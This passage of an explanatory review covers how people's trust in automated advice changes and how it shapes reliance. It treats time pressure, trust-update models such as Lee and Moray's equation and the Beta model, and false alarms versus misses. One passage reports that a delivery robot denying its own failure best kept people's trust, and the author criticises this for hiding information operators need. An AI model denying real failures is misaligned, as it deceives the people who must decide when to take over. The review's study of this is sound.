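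More output also brings more mistakes. On the same figures, the advice-first group would lose about 7.6 points through imperfect answers, compared with 5.2 for those who answered first. Seeing the advice first would still be better if each lost point did as much harm as an earned point did good, but worse if it did more than about twice as much harm. A firm sorting parcels might therefore show the advice first, but a hospital prescribing medicines probably shouldn't.

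Salatino and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and could accept or reject automated advice. People given 12 seconds to decide detected fewer of the automation's errors than those given 25. This could mean that they stopped checking, or that 12 seconds was too short to find the errors. To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how often people chose the right vehicle in 12 seconds without advice. If they usually did, the advice was making them miss answers they could have found themselves.

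The face experiment has this kind of baseline, because people answered before they saw the advice. Some of them gave up a right answer when the system was wrong. But people who are right 63% of the time on their own often have good reason to defer to a system that is right 92% of the time. It matters more that they deferred mainly when they were unsure. When the system was right, people who had been guessing changed their answer to match it on 30% of pairs, compared with 7% for those who had felt certain.

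### Workload and stakes

Time pressure at work often comes from the number of decisions rather than a time limit on each one. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists have many specimens to get through but no countdown on each slide. People with a heavy workload can still spend several minutes on a difficult case by spending less time on easy ones, but a fixed limit per case prevents this. Countdown experiments may therefore exaggerate how much a heavy workload harms difficult decisions, if people can recognise which ones are difficult.

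*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009) studied a task closer to this, in which planners matched missiles to missions and the timing requirements changed towards the end. Planners used the automation significantly more often under pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly, so using a tool more often need not mean leaving the decision to it. The refitted air traffic data described earlier suggest that a second task can change how people use advice, even if the time limit stays the same.

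High stakes can have the opposite effect on speed. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, which people get right only about 55% of the time. Participants answered first, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. The advice was right for half of the reviews, but participants did not know its accuracy.

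A correct answer earned a bonus of 50 cents. For some reviews, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents, and for others, people earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds. The threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over the first answer and 10% longer over the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The time limit reduced the average time per review from 30 seconds to about 20 and made people slightly less accurate. They left a third of the available time unused on average, so feeling hurried seems to have mattered more than the limit itself.

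The time limit worsened people's use of the advice most when it came with an explanation written by ChatGPT. These explanations had helped people use the advice well without extra pressure. Under the time limit, people were significantly less likely to correct a wrong answer after right advice, and also less likely to keep a right answer after wrong advice.

The results fit better with the time limit making people worse at telling right advice from wrong than with Haduong and Smith's conclusion that it made them rely more on the AI. Some participants did report simply going along with the AI, but if people in general had relied on it more, right advice should have corrected more of their mistakes. The explanations offered little protection against wrong advice, because the researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify a given verdict and it could justify either one. A reader had to compare the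 explanation with the review to see whether it held up, and hurried people may have skipped that step.

Time pressure may also affect how responsible people feel. Salatino and colleagues had 36 military cadets and officers decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with 15 or 4 seconds per decision, and with or without AI recommendations. After each decision, participants rated their responsibility from −100 (not at all responsible) to 100 (fully responsible). The average was 73.3 with 15 seconds and 70.8 with 4 seconds. The AI recommendations had a larger effect, lowering the average from 75.2 to 69.1.

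Salatino and colleagues expected the shorter deadline to increase reliance on the AI, but they analysed how often people attacked and how responsible they felt, not how often they agreed with the recommendations. Their analysis therefore doesn't show that greater reliance caused the drop in felt responsibility. People may feel less responsible for any hurried decision, with or without advice.

### Giving people more time to think

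If hurry leads people to accept bad advice, designers could try to slow them down, for example by making them answer before they see the advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues, a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues found that this kind of enforced thinking reduced over-reliance, with more benefit for people who enjoy mental effort.

When the alien puzzles were timed, people who answered before seeing the advice agreed with bad advice 44% of the time, compared with 59% for people who saw the advice first. Those who answered first also spent 14 seconds longer on each puzzle, about a third more, but didn't score significantly higher. Without timers, answering first had no significant effect on agreement with bad advice.

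The benefit of answering before seeing advice may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they agreed with bad advice. Under time pressure, those who agreed more often scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other group scored about the same either way and was quicker with the advice first. A system could in principle require an initial answer only from people who tend to accept bad advice, and only on hard cases.

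An adaptive system would have to identify early which people tend to agree with bad advice. In this experiment, no personality trait measured by questionnaire significantly predicted that tendency, including enjoyment of mental effort. Behaviour predicted it better, since people who often agreed with bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. The 15-point gain is less certain, because it comes from an exploratory analysis of part of the sample, and Swaroop and colleagues did not test an adaptive system.

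More time can also help when people are not required to give their own answer first. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people who had more time to decide drew more on their own knowledge and were less inclined to accept the AI's recommendation. Haduong and Smith describe the same research as adding a delay before the advice appeared. These are different measures, since a delay lets people form their own view before they see the advice, while extra time afterwards lets them check it.

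More time will not help much if people cannot use it to gather better evidence. In the hotel review experiment, the threat of losing money led people to think for longer but did not make them more accurate. A short review offers few clues to its origin. In research by Levy and colleagues, cited by Swaroop and colleagues, people annotating clinical texts spent longer on cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them.

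Removing a deadline may not restore careful checking either. In another experiment with the alien puzzles, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between five-minute sessions with and without timers. People who saw the advice first agreed with bad advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. This seems to be partly because people who had worked with timers stayed fast after the timers were removed. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that these people had formed a habit of working quickly, even if it made them less accurate.

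## How trust changes from one use to the next

An inspector who learns after each item whether the light was right can revise their opinion of it thousands of times. Researchers usually study this process by asking people to rate their trust after every trial, then looking for an equation that reproduces the ratings. Such an equation describes people's attitudes, which their behaviour may not follow.

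### A time series from a juice plant

One of the earliest equations for changes in trust came from an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe the procedure in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each one. A pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump was working and dropped sharply after each fault.

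The drop also lasted beyond the trial with the fault. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that the effects of both brief and continuous faults were spread over several trials. An equation for trust therefore needs some memory. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, give Lee and Moray's version as

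T(t) = φ₁T(t − 1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t − 1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t − 1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t. P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F indicates whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ set how strongly performance and faults affect trust. The three φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial, and a(t) is random noise.

Suppose, for illustration, that φ₁ is 0.8, performance stays constant, and a fault immediately lowers trust by two points, with no separate delayed effect. Trust is then 1.6 points below its usual level after one more trial, 1.0 after three and 0.2 after ten. In this equation, a fault lowers trust by the same amount whether it is the operator's first or fiftieth, and its effect fades at the same rate.

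The trust ratings behind the equation may have followed performance too closely. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) quotes the instructions, which told participants that they would be assessing "the plant's performance" on four criteria, including trust. Participants may therefore have rated how well the plant was running rather than how much they trusted it. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues also object that Lee and Moray did not explain why the effects should simply add up.

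### Why failures count for more

Yang and colleagues describe three patterns in how trust changes. Trust changes from its previous level rather than starting afresh with each use (continuity). Failures lower trust more than successes raise it (negativity bias). With repeated use of the same system, an average person's trust settles (stabilisation).

Their own experiment measured how much trust changed from one use to the next. Seventy-five people saw 150 pictures for two seconds each, then did a distracting task. On each of 40 trials, they tried to recognise which of two pictures they had seen before, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew that it was imperfect, but not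 how often it was wrong.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

When people gave the same answers before and after the advice, wrong advice changed trust about three times as much as right advice. In the rest of the table, trust also depended on how well the person had done. Right advice raised trust more when the person's first answer had been wrong, which makes sense if people value an aid for what it adds to their own ability. Wrong advice lowered trust more when the person followed it and got the answer wrong (−5.0) than when they kept their own right answer (−3.7), although the aid had made the same mistake in both cases.

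However, even a harmless mistake lowered trust. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes a similar result from process control, where temporary errors lowered trust even though they did not affect the system's long-term operation.

Failures can change trust more than successes do even when people weigh every outcome equally. If someone has seen an aid be right eight times out of ten and estimates its accuracy from that record, one more success raises the estimate from 80% to 82%, while a failure lowers it to 73%. The failure has four times the effect because it is more surprising when the aid is usually right. At an estimate of 75%, the ratio would be three to one, roughly what Yang and colleagues observed. Much of the asymmetry in their experiment could therefore come from ordinary learning about a fairly good aid.

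Fixed steps also cannot describe how trust changes over a whole session. If trust started at 70, rose by 1.4 after each success and fell by 4.3 after each failure, then after 40 trials it would be 58 with the 70% aid, 80 with the 80% aid and 103 with the 90% aid, which is above the top of the scale. The actual averages were 57, 74 and 82. Trust in the best aid must have risen in smaller steps as it got higher or as people gained experience.

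### Trust as a weighted count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which the steps shrink automatically. It treats a person's trust rating after trial i, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a draw from a Beta distribution, a family of curves confined to that range. Two numbers, α and β, determine the curve's shape, and the predicted rating is its average:

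trust = α / (α + β)

After a success, α increases by a fixed amount s and β stays the same. After a failure, β increases by a fixed amount f and α stays the same. Each person has four parameters: the starting values α₀ and β₀, which reflect what they expect before using the system, and the weights s and f. After any number of trials, the prediction is

trust = (α₀ + s × successes) / (α₀ + s × successes + β₀ + f × failures)

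For example, a person might start with α = 4 and β = 2, then add 1 for each success and 3 for each failure.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first trial | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| After ten successes | 14 | 2 | 0.875 |
| After one failure | 14 | 5 | 0.74 |
| After ten more successes | 24 | 5 | 0.83 |

The one failure lowers trust by 0.14, and ten further successes restore only about two thirds of that loss. The ratings should also become less scattered, because the distribution narrows as the total grows. Its standard deviation falls from 0.18 at the start to 0.07 at the end.

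If the system succeeds with a constant probability r, trust eventually settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

If successes and failures weigh equally, trust settles at r, the system's reliability. If a failure weighs three times as much as a success, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75 rather than 0.9, and further experience does not close the gap.

This formula can roughly separate real bias from ordinary learning. Applied to the final ratings from the picture experiment, it gives failures 1.8 times the weight of successes for the 70% aid, 1.4 times for the 80% aid and 2.0 times for the 90% aid. People seem to have given failures extra weight, but less than the three-to-one difference in step size suggests. The calculation assumes that trust had settled within 40 trials and that a rating of 80 means "right 80% of the time", neither of which is certain.

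Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. A detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable helped them, and they rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang used what they had learned from the other 38 people, the person's first ten ratings and one rating in every ten after that. They re-estimated the person's parameters with each new rating. For most people, a failure had a larger estimated weight than a success.

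The Beta model's typical prediction error was 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for Optimo, a 2015 model by Xu and Dudek. Both differences were statistically significant. With a rating only every 25 trials, its error rose to 0.085.

Optimo was at a disadvantage in this comparison. It models trust as a hidden state and estimates it partly from when a person steps in to correct the robot, but Guo and Yang removed that information so that all the models would use the same record of successes and failures. Testing a simpler method would also have been informative. Because most people's ratings settled down, repeating a person's last known rating might have predicted the next nine quite well.

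The Beta model's main advantage over Lee and Moray's equation is that experience makes trust harder to shift. This is sensible if the system stays the same, as Guo and Yang assume, but a problem if it changes. Suppose the person in the illustration has seen 90 successes and 10 failures, which puts trust at 0.75. A software update then lowers the system's reliability from 90% to 60%. Trust would eventually fall to 0.33, but after 20 more trials, with 12 successes and 8 failures, it would still be 0.65. Trust would adapt faster under Lee and Moray's equation because the influence of older experience fades.

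People may be even slower to notice a decline than the Beta model predicts. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that tracks a person's trust alongside an estimate of the system's trustworthiness. In one session, that estimate dropped from 0.925 to 0.73 while the participant's trust stayed at 0.66. Trust then rose to 0.88 although the system had not improved. Across the 144 logged steps, people mostly failed to respond when the system got worse. The data are limited, but they give a reason not to treat stable trust as evidence that a person has judged the system correctly.

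When trust stabilises, Douer and Meyer's check on whether the responsibility share levels off also becomes harder to interpret. If reliance follows trust, the share could level off because people have learned how good the system is, or because they have stopped paying attention to its record.

### Whether an early failure does lasting harm

In the Beta model, a failure on the first trial lowers final trust by the same amount as a later failure, though many people would expect it to lower trust more. If the person in the illustration sees a failure first and then twenty successes, α is again 24 and β is again 5, so trust again ends at 0.83. None of the published model's four parameters concerns the order of events, and the prediction depends only on the starting values and the numbers of successes and failures.

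The order of successes and failures does affect trust along the way. A failure on the first trial lowers trust from 0.67 to 0.44, while a failure after ten successes lowers it less, from 0.875 to 0.74. But trust returns to its previous level after only six successes following the early failure, compared with 21 following the later one.

In Lee and Moray's equation, by contrast, the effect of a fault fades over time, so a failure on the first of 21 trials should reduce final trust less than a failure on the eleventh. With a carry-over of 0.8, about 1% of the early failure's effect remains at the end, compared with 11% of the later one's. So neither equation gives an early failure more weight in the long run.

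A first impression could last if people learn about an aid only while using it. Suppose an operator switches the aid off whenever trust falls below 0.5 and learns nothing about it while it is off. A failure on the first trial lowers trust to 0.44, so the operator switches the aid off and never sees the twenty successes that would have restored trust. An operator who sees the same failure on trial 11 still has a trust of 0.74 and keeps using the aid. The two operators end up with very different levels of trust, even though they have the same aid and follow the same updating rule.

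Another way to build in a lasting influence is to add a fixed expectation. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a 2017 model by Akash and colleagues in which trust moves on each trial towards three things: the latest experience, a running average of past trust, and an "expectation bias" that stays constant throughout the interaction. If experience is steady, trust settles at a weighted average of that experience and the expectation:

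trust = (αₑ × experience + α_b × expectation) / (αₑ + α_b)

Here αₑ and α_b are the rates at which trust moves toward experience and toward expectation. Someone who expects little from an aid will therefore trust it less than its record warrants, however long they use it. This expectation is set before the first use, so it represents a preconception, not the effect of a bad first trial. It could represent a first impression only if it formed during the first few trials and then stayed fixed.

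Experiments that show people a success, a failure and a recovery do not settle which account is right. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), participants worked with a robot on construction tasks. Their average trust was 65.3 before any hands-on experience, rose to 76.5 after the robot delivered materials successfully, and dropped to 57.0 after it failed. The robot then apologised and displayed a sad face, and trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, the apology restored 38% of the loss, and trust ended at 61.0.

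Trust recovered less fully the second time, but the tasks were different, so the cause could be the task or the robot's earlier failure. Trust also rose much faster after the apology than the Beta model can predict, since in that model trust changes only after a success or a failure. People evidently respond both to a failure and to what the system communicates about it.

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, compared several such responses. While busy with another task, participants could let a robot make deliveries on its own or steer it by hand. Long explanations repaired trust most effectively after a failure, and denying the failure was most effective at preventing trust from falling. Restoring trust is therefore a poor goal in itself, because a robot that denies a real failure keeps people's trust by hiding information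 they need to decide when to take over.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that Kahr and colleagues found that a model's accuracy and people's earlier interactions with it both strongly affected reliance. This does not show that the order of outcomes matters, because trust in the Beta model also depends on history, through the number of successes and failures. To show that order matters, an experiment would have to give two groups the same outcomes in different orders and compare their final trust. Equal trust would favour the Beta model. Lower trust after a late failure would favour Lee and Moray's equation, and lower trust after an early failure would point to a first impression or to people giving up on the aid.

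### People who do not follow the curve

Some people's trust follows a quite different pattern from the average curve. Guo and Yang sorted their 39 participants by how badly the Beta model predicted their ratings and how low those ratings were, and found three types. The trust of "Bayesian decision makers" followed the model fairly closely, responding to the system's performance and then settling. The trust of "oscillators" kept swinging widely. "Disbelievers" had very low trust throughout, and four participants almost always gave ratings close to zero.

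These labels are weaker evidence of how people reason than they seem. The sorting depended partly on the model's prediction error, so a "Bayesian" is in effect someone whose trust the Beta model predicts well. An oscillator might be reacting to something the model leaves out, such as how hard each image was or whether they had spotted the threat themselves. The picture experiment shows that such details affect trust.

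Other researchers have found the same types under different conditions. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) note that Bhat and colleagues found them in a task with linked decisions. Chung and Yang themselves found them among 130 people using a threat detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. Disbelievers were the least likely to follow the detector without checking the images. They tended to score high on neuroticism and to expect little benefit from the technology.

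A decision tree using seven personal characteristics predicted a person's type with 70% accuracy. The usefulness of that prediction depends on how common each type is. If 60% of people belonged to one type, always guessing that type would be right 60% of the time. The seven came from a survey of 28 characteristics, one or two of which would probably appear to matter by chance alone.

A model with a single number for trust also cannot separate trust in a detector's alarms from trust in its "clear" signals. In this experiment's 62% condition, alarms were right in 8 cases out of 44, or 18%, while "clear" signals were right in 54 out of 56, or 96%. In the 70% condition, the figures were 67% and 75%. A person in the 62% condition had good reason to distrust alarms and trust "clear" signals, but had to express both in one rating. The Beta model also adds the same amount for a false alarm as for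 a missed threat. It would need at least a separate pair of counts for each signal to describe an inspector who should treat the two differently.

People differ in how often they revise their opinion of an AI, as well as in how much they revise it. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On each trial, participants saw the AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be correct in future. The rating did not change in 67.3% of the 7,200 trials.

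On average, people moved their ratings about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark that works much like the Beta model with equal weights (a slope of 0.49, where 1 would match the benchmark). The slope was 0.95 on trials where the rating changed, but leaving out the trials with no change is bound to make people look more responsive. Biswas and colleagues warn against concluding that people either ignore an outcome or learn from it almost perfectly.

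People may also learn from an outcome without changing their rating. The benchmark often gives a person's initial belief the weight of ten trials. Someone who starts at 70% should then move to 73% after a success or 64% after a failure. After five successes, a sixth should add only about one percentage point, and many people would not bother to move a slider for so small a change. Consistent with this, the reanalysis also found that ratings were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person expected. Smooth curves of average trust may therefore combine many small, unreported changes with a few large, reported ones.

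### When nobody says whether the advice was right

In the picture experiment, the threat-detection task and Biswas and colleagues' data, people received feedback on every trial. Guo and Yang's model also assumes that the outcome is known as soon as the task is over, which they list as a limitation. Many workplaces don't provide such immediate feedback. For example, an inspector who rejects an item after a red light may never find out whether it was defective.

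Without feedback, α and β in the Beta model never change, and trust stays where the person's expectations put it. Partial feedback can be worse, because it may be a biased sample. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and the operator hears about every mistake, because customers complain, but only one success in five. In 100 uses, the operator hears of 10 failures and 18 successes. Even if successes and failures count equally, trust settles at 0.64. An operator who hears of successes but not failures would end up trusting the system too much.

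Lu and Yin, cited by Biswas and colleagues, found that people with limited feedback on an AI's performance fall back on rules of thumb, which can make them rely on the AI too much or too little. One obvious rule is to judge the advice by whether it agrees with one's own view.

This rule can mislead in both directions, as the inspector from the worked example shows. After looking at an item for one second, the inspector is right 69% of the time without help, and the light is right 87% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two agree on about 64% of items. An inspector who forms a view before seeing the light and treats every disagreement as the light's mistake will therefore think the light is right only about 64% of the time, instead of 87%.

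If the inspector instead sees the light first and compares it with their final decision, the light will seem right almost always, because a rational inspector with one second to look follows it 98% of the time. To an inspector with the same eyesight, the same light can look 64% or 98% accurate, depending on whether they make the comparison before or after the advice influences them.

The time available for each decision can therefore affect what people learn over many decisions. With four seconds to look, the inspector's unaided view agrees with the light on about three quarters of items, which is closer to the light's true accuracy. A faster belt makes the inspector's own view less accurate, so the light appears to be wrong more often. Trust could then fall just when the inspector has more reason to rely on the light. If the inspector compares the light with their final decisions instead,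 a faster belt makes the light look more accurate, although the light has not changed.

A firm could reduce both errors by carefully re-testing a random sample of items, including those the inspector rejected, and telling the inspector how often the light was right. In the Beta model, trust reaches the same final level with feedback on one item in twenty as with feedback on every item, but takes about twenty times as many items to get there.

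## When changing trust turns into compliance, and when it does not

An inspector who knows exactly how accurate the light is still has to decide whether to follow it. That decision also depends on how good the inspector thinks their own eyes are, how much effort it takes to change the way they work, and the consequences of each mistake. A trust rating doesn't measure these things, so trust and behaviour can change at different times and by different amounts.

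### Trust compared with self-confidence

In the juice plant experiments, Lee asked operators to rate their trust in the automation and their self-confidence in controlling the plant by hand. In one experiment, an equation that combined the two ratings with a fixed bias for each operator accounted for 61% to 87% of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. A later experiment showed that these biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation.

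*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes an equation that Lee and Moray published in 1994. In it, operators' use of automation depended on the difference between their trust and their self-confidence, and on how much they had used the automation before. Some of the equation's good fit may therefore come from operators repeating their past behavior.

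The comparison explains why two operators who trust a pump equally can use it differently, because the one with more confidence in manual control has less reason to hand it over. It also explains how use can change when trust doesn't. If a faster belt makes inspectors less confident in their own judgment, they can start following the light more often without trusting it more.

However, people do not always hand over control when they are doing badly. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that very few operators switched to automatic control when disturbances affected their manual control. They kept working by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible and left them no choice.

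### A gradual fall in trust and a sudden switch

Gao and Lee built the comparison into a model based on decision field theory, an evidence accumulation model in which the running total is a person's preference for one option over another. They extended the theory to a series of linked decisions, in which each choice affects what the operator learns before the next.

Leaving out random noise, the main equations are

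belief(n) = belief(n − 1) + (1 / b₁) × [capability(n − 1) − belief(n − 1)]

trust(n) = (1 − s) × trust(n − 1) + s × belief(n)

preference(n) = trust(n) − self-confidence(n)

Capability is how well the automation works, and belief is the operator's estimate of it. The number b₁ is 1 if the display conveys capability perfectly and larger if it conveys it poorly. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust follows belief. Self-confidence follows the operator's manual capability in the same way.

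Operators stay in their current mode while their preference is between −θ and +θ. They switch from automation to manual control only when it falls below −θ, and from manual control to automation only when it rises above +θ.

For example, suppose self-confidence stays at 0.7 and the automation's capability drops from 1 to 0.2 for four trials before a repair restores it. With one update per trial and values that Gao and Lee used (b₁ = 2, s = 0.5, θ = 0.27), the model gives the following.

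| | Trust | Preference | Control in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 1.00 | +0.30 | Automatic |
| After 1 faulty trial | 0.80 | +0.10 | Automatic |
| After 2 faulty trials | 0.60 | −0.10 | Automatic |
| After 3 faulty trials | 0.45 | −0.25 | Automatic |
| After 4 faulty trials | 0.35 | −0.35 | Manual |
| After 2 good trials | 0.65 | −0.05 | Manual |
| After 7 good trials | 0.97 | +0.27 | Automatic |

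Trust falls steadily, but use stays at 100% for three trials and then drops to zero. Use also takes longer to recover than to collapse. The operator trusts the automation more after two good trials (0.65) than after two faulty ones (0.60), yet now works by hand. The trust rating alone is therefore not enough to determine whether the operator is using the automation.

The table applies to operators who can watch the automation's performance while working by hand. In Gao and Lee's example, air traffic controllers can see how a radar is performing even when they do not accept its information, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorting only by using it. In cases like the photocopier, belief in the automation drifts slowly back towards its starting value in the model. If it covers 2% of the remaining distance on each trial, as with one setting that Gao and Lee tried, the operator in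 the example would take about 160 trials to return to the repaired automation instead of seven, though random noise could make the switch happen sooner. Gao and Lee suggest that whether operators could see the automation's performance without using it may explain why use recovered quickly after faults in some experiments and not in others.

They tested the model on an experiment in which 24 people ran the juice plant for 38 four-minute trials, with faults in either automatic or manual control. Some heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard meaningless noise. In most trials, people used automatic control either all the time or not at all. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the use of automatic control across the four conditions.

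Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly to fit the same data, so these figures do not show how well it would predict new behaviour. They also tested the effect of changing individual settings. In the condition with the 79% fit, removing the threshold reduced the fit to 6%. Removing the delay between belief and trust reduced it only to 77%, and removing the delay between capability and belief raised it to 80%. The data therefore strongly support a threshold, but provide little evidence about which of the two delays slows people down.

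Across many simulated operators, the model produces an S-shaped curve:

probability of using automation = 1 / (1 + e^(−5.13 × (trust − self-confidence + 0.09)))

When the difference between trust and self-confidence rises from −0.25 to +0.25, use of automation rises from 31% to 85%. When the difference rises from +0.5 to +1, use rises only from 95% to almost 100%. How much a given gain in trust changes behaviour therefore depends on how close the operator was to switching.

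The threshold could also account for time pressure. Under a rule from the original theory, the threshold gets smaller as the time limit gets shorter, so hurried operators should switch in response to smaller differences, and more often. Gao and Lee did not test this because their data involved no such time limit, so they kept the threshold constant.

A threshold makes sense when switching takes effort, as when an operator takes over a running plant. An inspector can easily follow the light on one item and ignore it on the next, so their behaviour may change more smoothly. Even in the plant, operators who are losing trust may change what they look at before they change how they control the plant. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they did not trust it.

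### What false alarms and misses change

A single preference for or against automation is too simple to describe an inspector who can respond differently to red and green signals. In theory, false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because they make alerts less believable, while misses should mainly reduce reliance in the narrow sense, because they make the absence of an alert less reassuring.

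In the gauge-watching experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the two effects look clearly separate on some measures and linked on others. Each participant completed 80 test trials, and the gauge failed in half of them. One faulty aid gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, while the other missed 32 failures but gave no false alarms, so both were right 60% of the time. The totals below follow from the published agreement rates.

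| Aid | Alerts that were correct | Complied with alerts | Silences that were correct | Took no action after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 96% | 100% | 93% |
| Many false alarms | 56% | 67% | 100% | 92% |
| Many misses | 100% | 100% | 56% | 48% |

By this measure, false alarms reduced only compliance and misses reduced only narrow reliance. But people whose aid gave false alarms were worse at their other task, steering a cursor, even on trials when the aid was silent and the gauge was fine. Apparently they kept checking the gauge. This checking did not show up in their answers, because someone who checks a working gauge takes no action, and neither does someone who trusts the silence.

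Dixon and colleagues describe similar signs in earlier studies with simulated drones. In one, misses affected only narrow reliance, while false alarms appeared to affect both responses, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. In another, eye tracking showed that frequent false alarms drew people's attention to the raw data and away from their other tasks.

Some overlap between the two effects can be reasonable. Suppose that 40% of items are defective and a light misses one defect in ten. If it gives false alarms on 10% of intact items, a green light is right 93% of the time. If it gives false alarms on 60% of them, a green light is right only 86% of the time, because fewer intact items get a green light while the number of missed defects stays the same. An inspector should therefore rely on a green light a little less when false alarms are more frequent.

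This doesn't explain the result with the gauge, since the false-alarm aid was always right when it was silent, and participants knew which kind of error to expect. The bad alerts may have led them to distrust the whole aid. But they may also have been preparing for the next alert. An alert came in nine trials out of ten and was wrong almost half the time, so looking at the gauge in advance would have helped them judge it. Poorer steering could reflect distrust of the alerts and not of the silence.

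### Inferring trust from behaviour

Some researchers have tried to infer trust from people's behaviour as they work, so that a system can adapt without constantly asking for ratings. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) did this with online participants in a simulated search for gunmen. Participants completed three missions of 15 buildings each. Before each building, a robot recommended light or heavy armour, and it was right 70% of the time.

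A search took 7 seconds in heavy armour and 3 seconds in light armour, but if gunmen were inside, searching in light armour led to an injury that added another 20 seconds. The robot gave explanations at three levels of "transparency". At the low level, it reported only whether it had detected gunmen and which armour to wear. The medium level added a bar showing its estimate of the danger, and the high level also added seven thermal images of the building's interior.

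Akash and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when the relevant state is hidden. They assumed that a person's trust and workload are each either low or high at any moment. Both can change with each recommendation, depending on what the robot recommends, whether its last recommendation was right, and how much information it shows. The model infers trust and workload from whether the person complies and how long they take to respond.

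The model uses decision time only to estimate workload, with fitted averages of about 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload. It estimates trust from compliance alone, so someone who agrees at once and someone who agrees after carefully studying the images get the same trust estimate, although the second person may have reached the answer independently.

Akash and colleagues estimated the model from the behaviour of 196 people. People in the high-trust state complied 98% of the time, and people in the low-trust state rejected the advice more than 99% of the time. Because these probabilities are so extreme, the trust estimate closely follows the person's last decision. If the estimated chance of high trust is 80%, one act of compliance raises it to 99.9% and one rejection lowers it to 8%.

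The costs of the task make it doubtful that this hidden state is really trust. Half of the buildings contained gunmen, so after a recommendation of light armour there was still a 30% chance of meeting them. Following the recommendation would take an average of

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds

compared with 7 seconds in heavy armour. Following it would save time only if the robot was right more than 80% of the time. After a recommendation of heavy armour, choosing light armour would take 17 seconds on average, so following the robot was clearly better.

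A person who correctly judged the robot to be 70% accurate, and had no other evidence, should therefore have followed every recommendation of heavy armour and rejected every recommendation of light armour. In the model, this would count as trust rising and falling from one building to the next, although the person's opinion of the robot never changed. Participants did not know the robot's accuracy, so they could not make this exact calculation, but they complied more with heavy-armour advice. Akash and colleagues describe this as over-trust and a sign of caution, although following that advice was the quickest choice on average.

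The thermal images create a similar problem because they give people their own evidence, which can justify rejecting the robot's advice in one building even if their general trust in it has not changed.

Akash and colleagues then used the estimates to choose how much information the robot should show before each building. Their policy balanced correct decisions against quick responses. When both had equal weight, the policy never used high transparency, because people took too long to study the images. When correct decisions had 91% or 95% of the weight, it showed the images to people who seemed very likely to trust the robot, so that they would not simply follow it.

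In tests with 197 new participants, the adaptive policies led to better decisions than constant low transparency, but not better than constant high transparency. They led to faster decisions than constant high transparency, but not faster than constant low transparency. The policy with a weight of 91% produced better but slower decisions than constant medium transparency. The adaptive system offered a compromise between accuracy and speed, but it is less clear that estimating trust improved that compromise. Switching between low and high transparency at random might also have produced results between the two, but none of the six policies tested did this.

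### Agreement without influence

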